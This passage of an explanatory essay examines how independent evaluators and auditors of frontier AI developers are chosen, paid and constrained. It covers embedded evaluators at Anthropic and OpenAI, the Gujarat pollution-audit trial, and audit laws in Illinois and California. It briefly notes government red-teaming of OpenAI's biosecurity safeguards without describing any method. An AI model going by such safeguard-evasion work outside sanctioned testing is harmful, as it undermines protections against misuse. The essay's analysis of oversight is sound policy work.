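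Some researchers move from outside evaluators to developers. Mikita Balesni left Apollo Research for OpenAI, and Tomek Korbak left the UK AI Security Institute to work there too. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed both of them and a third safety researcher, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the two men believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators will learn less from OpenAI's employees, even with formal permission to interview them.

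The hope of being invited back is probably an evaluator's strongest tie to a developer, because an evaluator can turn down a fee but cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone tells them so.

### A government tester without legal powers

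The government funds the UK AI Security Institute, so the institute does not rely on fees or donors. It still depends on developers for access, because no British law requires them to hand over an unreleased model. OpenAI works with the institute and its American counterpart under voluntary agreements, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of an OpenAI announcement. From May 2025, the institute's staff tried to get round OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, working to a weekly schedule and using tools that the company does not release to the public.

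Weekly testing helps a company fix weaknesses before criminals find them. It also makes the testers partly responsible for the result. After months of helping to improve a safeguard, they may find it awkward to tell the public that it is still inadequate.

Like METR, the institute has staff ties to AI companies. It recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, from OpenAI. Unlike a non-profit, it also has a conflict of interest from belonging to a government that wants AI companies to invest in Britain. In July 2025, ministers signed a partnership with OpenAI that covered possible investment in data centres and security research. The institute has some leverage, because a developer would risk more political trouble by shutting out the British state than by dropping a small non-profit. But its officials may hesitate to use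 it against a company whose investment their ministers want.

### The promise to bring evaluators inside

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers let evaluators work inside their companies, and committed Anthropic to doing so. According to Reuters, he wanted the evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the commitment, and OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence". Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included independent evaluation but no details of how it should work.

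Two people told Reuters anonymously that, in contract negotiations as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, because they feared that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals. One of the two said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at another developer at the same time. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions and what they published. It confirmed that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports and said it only removes confidential information.

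Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, which belongs to the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic will pay for this work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025, and Anthropic says they are developing products together for heavily regulated industries. Accenture could therefore lose much more than an evaluation fee by offending Anthropic. An open letter from evaluators, signed by more than 200 researchers, sets out minimum conditions for this work and argues against such commercial ties. These ties also conflict with Anthropic's own criteria. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the company wants evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of the developer they assess.

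METR meets that condition much better. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on similar risks, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the design of Anthropic's models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes METR as the only evaluator so far at the highest of three levels.

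OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but objected that they get far less access than an employee. The table compares the terms at the two companies whose access and publication rules are both known.

| Evaluator | Access | Company's power over publication |
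|---|---|---|
| Lowest level at Anthropic, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio | Narrow reviews | Anthropic must give permission |
| Middle level at Anthropic | More information | No permission needed |
| METR at Anthropic | Tools and systems broadly like those of the company's own risk teams, for six people | No permission needed, but Anthropic can require removals in narrow, predefined categories |
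| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers, for six people over four months | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and researchers, for six weeks | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR may say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's removals were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they were. Apollo may explain how removals affect its conclusions. Under an additional rule, Apollo can publish what OpenAI's staff tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

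Suppose an OpenAI researcher told Apollo that managers had ignored a warning about a model. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo found no document to prove it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement, and explain how this limited its conclusions. Readers would know that something was missing but not that it concerned an ignored warning. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also lets the company keep true statements out of the report when Apollo can't document them.

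METR's assessment at OpenAI covers misbehaviour during the company's largest training run of its kind to date, and METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that the assessment is narrower than the survey METR had proposed, and the two have yet to agree on the scope of a second study. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, so its work resembles consulting more than public scrutiny. As thezvi points out, none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The three researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, all closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise.

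### Whether embedding adds knowledge or dependence

An evaluator embedded at a company, with a laptop on its network, can find problems that nobody thought to ask about and compare official answers with what staff told each other at the time. METR's 2025 review relied on documents that Anthropic chose to share and one structured interview, but METR can now look for itself at Anthropic. More access does not remove the limits of the tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to be sure results mean much outside the specific settings of a test.

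Six people also cannot read everything a large developer produces. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that such a team will spend most of its time keeping up. It could miss a serious problem that it was allowed to see, and the company could then cite the team's presence as reassurance.

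Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for a public authority, and a bank cannot remove them. Even with that protection, they can grow too close to the banks they supervise. A 2009 internal review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that its supervisors were too deferential to banks. METR's team has less protection than bank examiners because it has no legal right to stay.

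METR's terms at Anthropic limit the danger because METR takes no fee, can publish without permission and can criticise removals. It has also published unfavourable findings about Anthropic. Its presence is therefore likely to improve public knowledge more than it weakens METR's judgement, provided that METR could realistically leave. A rule against working at two developers at once would make leaving harder, because an embedded team would have no other host. The Accenture arrangement offers similar access but much weaker protection, since the evaluator would put a wider business relationship at risk.

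Because OpenAI's assessments are short, evaluators have less time to become attached to the company, but being invited back matters more to them. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions. Transluce will have to decide how strongly to word its first findings while still waiting for that access.

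## Independence rules for auditors of AI developers

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor who reports too many problems may lose that client and deter others. METR avoids part of this conflict by taking no fee, but it works with developers at their invitation. Illinois will require large frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year from 2028, but the developer will still choose and pay the auditor. Economists who studied this arrangement among polluting factories in India found widespread false reporting. When they changed how auditors were chosen and paid, the auditors reported much more truthfully.

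### The pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Smaller plants hired private firms, which visited three times a year to measure pollution and reported to the plant and the regulator. The system's safeguards required auditors to have relevant degrees and get a new certificate every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

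These rules did not work. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors who charged so little were probably inventing measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe an experiment that they ran with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010. It covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. By random draw, 240 plants kept the old system and 233 got a new one, which differed in four ways:

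- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Plants in the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

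The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some plants in the old system, without telling the auditors. In 29% of cases at those plants, the auditor had reported a reading within the legal limit when the true reading was above it. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to do this, which implies a rate of about 6%.

Many of the false readings were just under the legal limit. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a shorter account of the trial, gives figures for particulates, the fine solids in smoke. Under the old system, 73% of auditors' readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. According to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), 59% of plants broke the particulate limit, but standard audits reported that only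 7% did.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both the old and new systems at once. These firms reported more truthfully at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, which is strong evidence that incentives mattered more than the auditors' skill or character.

Plants in the new system also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants cut back most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In a separate part of the trial, the researchers more than doubled government inspections at some plants. Officials issued more citations, but a preliminary analysis found no statistically significant fall in pollution.

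Honest auditing and the repeat visits cost about $580 extra per plant each year. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that leaves officials and auditors no choice. J-PAL, a research network that Duflo co-founded, presents this as a success but gives no figures on how accurate audits have been since.

### What may not work for AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. They also introduced most of the changes together, so they cannot separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of the fees or the repeat visits. They think the parts depend on one another. For example, if nobody repeats the readings, a plant can still bribe an auditor it didn't choose. A government that copied only the central pool could not count on similar results.

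The repeat visits would be the hardest part to copy. Two people can measure the same smoke with the same equipment and compare the numbers, but there is no equivalent measurement of whether a developer's safety argument is sound. There would also be no basis for paying a bonus for accuracy, because the danger in question may materialise years later or never. A second evaluator could more easily check other parts of an AI auditor's work, for example by rerunning a random fifth of the tests or confirming that the company followed the procedures in its own safety plan.

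Random assignment could also work less well for AI because very few organisations can examine a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants. If a regulator drew lots among four evaluators, each would expect to review the same developers again and might try to stay on good terms with all of them. Evaluators also learn a lot about a company from one review to the next, and drawing lots every year would waste some of that knowledge.

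The original problem may also be less severe in AI. The trial covered plants audited by private firms. Engineering colleges and similar institutions audited a more heavily regulated class of plants. Duflo and colleagues suspected that these auditors, mostly large non-profits with reputations to protect, had less reason to cheat, but had no data on them. METR is more like the colleges, while a consultancy that hopes to sell a developer other services is more like the private firms.

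### Illinois: compulsory audits, chosen by the developer

The audit rule in Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

Each developer must retain a third party every year to audit it. The developer may pay the auditor but "shall not condition any payment or the amount of any payment on the results". This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but a developer can still replace a critical auditor the following year, which is the pressure that corrupted the Gujarat audits. The Act also doesn't set a minimum fee, require rotation or assign anyone to repeat an auditor's work.

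The Act bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has "a financial interest in the other party", but does not define this phrase. It would almost certainly cover shares, but lawyers could dispute whether it covers a commercial partnership, such as the one between Anthropic and Accenture, which owns the evaluator Faculty. A non-profit whose main donor owns shares in a developer could probably still audit that developer, because the interest belongs to the donor.

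Individual auditors face no ban. The audit report must include their names, any conflicts of interest, and the firm's procedures for managing conflicts. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the law's requirements on conflict-of-interest screening and other matters as "detailed", but the law's conflict rules consist of one sentence about financial interests and a duty to disclose other conflicts.

The audit covers only one section of the Act, which requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It excludes the duties to report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections, although Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as covering compliance with the Act's obligations. Developers write their own frameworks, so an auditor could truthfully certify that a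 company had followed a weak one. More usefully, the auditor must also examine the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority.

Auditors can see everything "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but the developer can make them work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. A developer could use these restrictions to protect its secrets or to make a thorough audit very slow.

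The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It makes the redactions itself and must describe and justify them as far as confidentiality allows. Officials can ask to see the report, but the Act lets the developer redact their copy too. The auditor has no stated right to publish its own version or to comment on the redactions, as METR can at Anthropic. The Act does not allow redactions merely because a finding is embarrassing, but outsiders would struggle to prove that a company had misused its power to redact.

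A developer that skips the audit or fails to publish a compliant report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations. The first penalty is at most 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. Only the state's attorney general can sue. The same penalties apply to a developer that breaks its own framework, so a critical audit could lead to a fine. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who files a false report.

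Illinois already makes large developers share the state's costs of administering the Act. To make the system fairer, legislators could extend this levy to cover audit fees and let the state emergency agency appoint the auditors. From 2027, privately held developers must also tell the agency who owns 5% or more of them, which would help it spot an auditor whose backers have a stake in the developer. The agency can recommend changes to the law in its first annual report, due by January 2029.

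### California: rules for auditors, but little duty to hire one

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate people who sell AI audits. Neither law requires AI developers to get an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests otherwise.

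From January 2029, anyone who offers or conducts a covered AI audit in California must be registered with the state under AB 1405. A covered audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must describe their services, qualifications and procedures when they register, and keep their reports for at least ten years. Newsom has since ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year.

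AB 1405 restricts auditors' ties to AI developers more than Illinois does. According to Mondaq's summary, it bars an audit where "any financial, business, employment, or other interest" would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's objectivity. This would be much more likely to cover a partnership like Accenture's. AB 1405 also bars former employees of the audited company from working on an audit of matters for which they had material responsibility there in the previous 12 months. By comparison, the European Medicines Agency's restrictions on former industry employees last three years.

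Auditors also must not evaluate their own earlier work. This could be difficult for evaluators who help developers improve their safety measures. For example, Anthropic revised its 2025 sabotage report after a question from METR. Asking a question hardly makes the report METR's own work, but an evaluator that had spent months redesigning a company's safeguards should not then certify them.

SB 813 adds a voluntary second tier. The state can designate "independent verification organisations", which must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's sponsor. Newsom's order also raises the possibility of placing such organisations inside frontier developers. If the state chose them and guaranteed their access, they would have the legal basis that METR lacks.

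Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News that industry cannot "simply grade its own homework". Her law still allows frontier developers to assess themselves, because it doesn't require them to hire an auditor. They may choose to hire one because an audit can reduce their legal liability for harm, according to Mondaq. But a company that wants an audit as a legal defence will prefer a lenient auditor, so California could end up with the same kind of market as Gujarat's. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that a separate law, SB 1119, does require audits, in this case independent child-safety audits for operators of companion chatbots.

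### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. Trump's word "self-police", also quoted in CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*, fits because nobody can enforce the accord in court, although Trump has called it "morally binding".

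| | Illinois | California | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a frontier developer have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | Promised, not legally required |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | The developer | Normally the company that wants the audit | No rule announced |
| Which ties are barred? | A financial interest of either party in the other | Any interest likely to impair objectivity, review of one's own work, and recent responsibility for the subject | No rule announced |
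| What becomes public? | A summary and a redacted report | A register of auditors | No rule announced |
| What happens on a breach? | Developer pays up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Unregistered auditors may not sell covered audits | No legal penalty |

The accord does not appear to weaken the Illinois law. A developer may follow federal requirements instead of the state's only if a federal law, regulation or guidance document requires audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. A promise that a company can abandon does not meet that test. Federal guidance based on the accord might meet it if the guidance contained firm rules on auditors, and the Illinois agency would have to decide whether it did.

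The three approaches would work better together. Illinois creates demand for audits but has limited rules on who may do them, while California has more extensive rules but little demand. A San Francisco company might commission one audit to show compliance in both states, and its auditor would then have to meet California's standards too.

### Standards that evaluators write for themselves

The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have had such standards for decades, but evaluators are still writing them for audits of frontier AI.

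The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. A shared minimum gives an evaluator more bargaining power. If a developer demands the right to approve every sentence of a report, the evaluator can answer that no member would accept such terms. This works only if the other evaluators also refuse, because otherwise the developer can give its next model to one that accepts.

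An evaluators' group also has its own interests, since its members want work and access and may favour rules that suit how they already operate. Non-profits funded by donations, for example, have little reason to object to a strict rule on fees, but might resist one on donors who own shares in developers. If a court or regulator treated AEF-1 as best practice in Illinois, it would give legal weight to a text written by the evaluators that text governs. Accountants similarly set many of their own standards until the scandals of the early 2000s.

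AVERI, Miles Brundage's auditing institute, has focused on how far readers can rely on an audit. Its paper *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they check continuously and use methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them.

These levels would help readers compare reports that all use the word "independent". METR was open about the limits of its 2025 methods, but another evaluator might not be. Readers would also need to know the auditor's interests, because a high level of assurance would not prove that the auditor was free of ties. An auditor that depended on one developer for most of its income could still have excellent access to that developer's records.

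### What accountants may not do

American law on financial auditing became much stricter after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. An auditor in that position risks losing both kinds of work if it objects to the accounts.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars accounting firms from selling certain services to the public companies they audit, including bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuing assets and performing management functions. The ban is meant partly to protect the auditor from commercial pressure and partly to keep it from checking its own work. An equivalent rule for AI would stop an auditor from also building a developer's monitoring tools, advising on its safety framework or selling its models to other businesses. California's ban on self-review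 achieves some of this. Illinois has no comparable list of prohibited services.

Sarbanes-Oxley also requires the lead partner on an audit to step down after five years, though the firm can stay. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of requiring companies to change audit firms, as Duflo and colleagues recount, but the proposal failed. In 2014 the European Union adopted a general limit of ten years on how long a firm can audit the same listed company, bank or insurer. Member states can allow longer terms if the company puts the work out to tender or appoints joint auditors.

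Rotation alone didn't keep auditors honest in the Gujarat audits. Firms had to leave a plant after three years, much sooner than in Europe, and still filed false reports. Under such a rule, a lenient auditor loses one client but gains a reputation that attracts the next. For AI, rotating the lead auditor seems better than rotating firms, since a change of firm would lose scarce knowledge. The Illinois Act requires neither, but the lead auditor must sign each report, so readers will at least notice if the same person signs every year.

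American rules also bar an accounting firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or top finance officers worked on that company's audit at the firm during the previous year. AI evaluators lose staff to developers too, and could adopt a similar rule.

Financial auditors still get their fees from the companies they check. At a listed American company, a committee of independent directors hires the auditor, which puts some distance between the auditor and the managers. A public oversight board registers audit firms, inspects samples of their work and can fine them. These inspections are the closest equivalent to Gujarat's repeat visits, though inspectors review files rather than redo the whole audit. None of the American rules for AI auditors described above includes such inspections. A legislature borrowing only one thing from accounting would do better to choose inspections than rotation.

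### Whether strict rules would leave enough auditors

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include large technology companies, argues that Illinois has ordered audits before anyone is ready to do them. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the association says there is no standard method, no class of credentialed auditors and no agreement on what counts as evidence. This description is largely right, though the association's members would benefit from delay. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025), a staff analysis of an early version of the bill, also describes third-party AI audits as a recent development.

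Strict rules on ties to developers could make the shortage of qualified auditors worse. Many of the people who understand frontier models have recently worked for a developer, hold its shares or rely on it for access. Excluding all of them might leave the job to general consultants, whom a developer's engineers could mislead more easily. Former employees of a private AI company may also have to wait until the company allows them to sell their shares, whereas an expert with shares in a listed drug company can sell them quickly.

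Gujarat's experience suggests that the supply of auditors is not fixed. Several of the most reputable auditors there had cut back or stopped auditing because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit. When the researchers offered stricter conditions and better pay, more auditors applied than they needed. This was a small market for routine measurements, and no fee could quickly produce fifty people who know how to examine an unreleased model. But bad incentives can drive good auditors away, so stricter rules may attract some of the auditors they are expected to drive away.

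Regulators can also set different independence rules for different roles on an audit team. The Illinois Act counts experience of "employing or contracting with" specialists as evidence of competence, so an audit firm does not need every expert on its permanent staff. A former OpenAI engineer with unsold shares could explain a training method to the team, while a lead auditor without such ties decided what to write. The European Medicines Agency uses experts with conflicts of interest as witnesses in this way.

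The shortage is most serious for judgements about whether a new model is safe. It should be less serious for the audits that Illinois requires, where much of the work is checking whether a company did what it promised. Lawyers, security specialists and experienced auditors from other industries can do much of this with technical help, and few of them have ever worked for a frontier developer. But they may have other business with one, because the large accounting and consulting firms best placed to enter the market also sell AI services, often in partnership with the companies they would audit.
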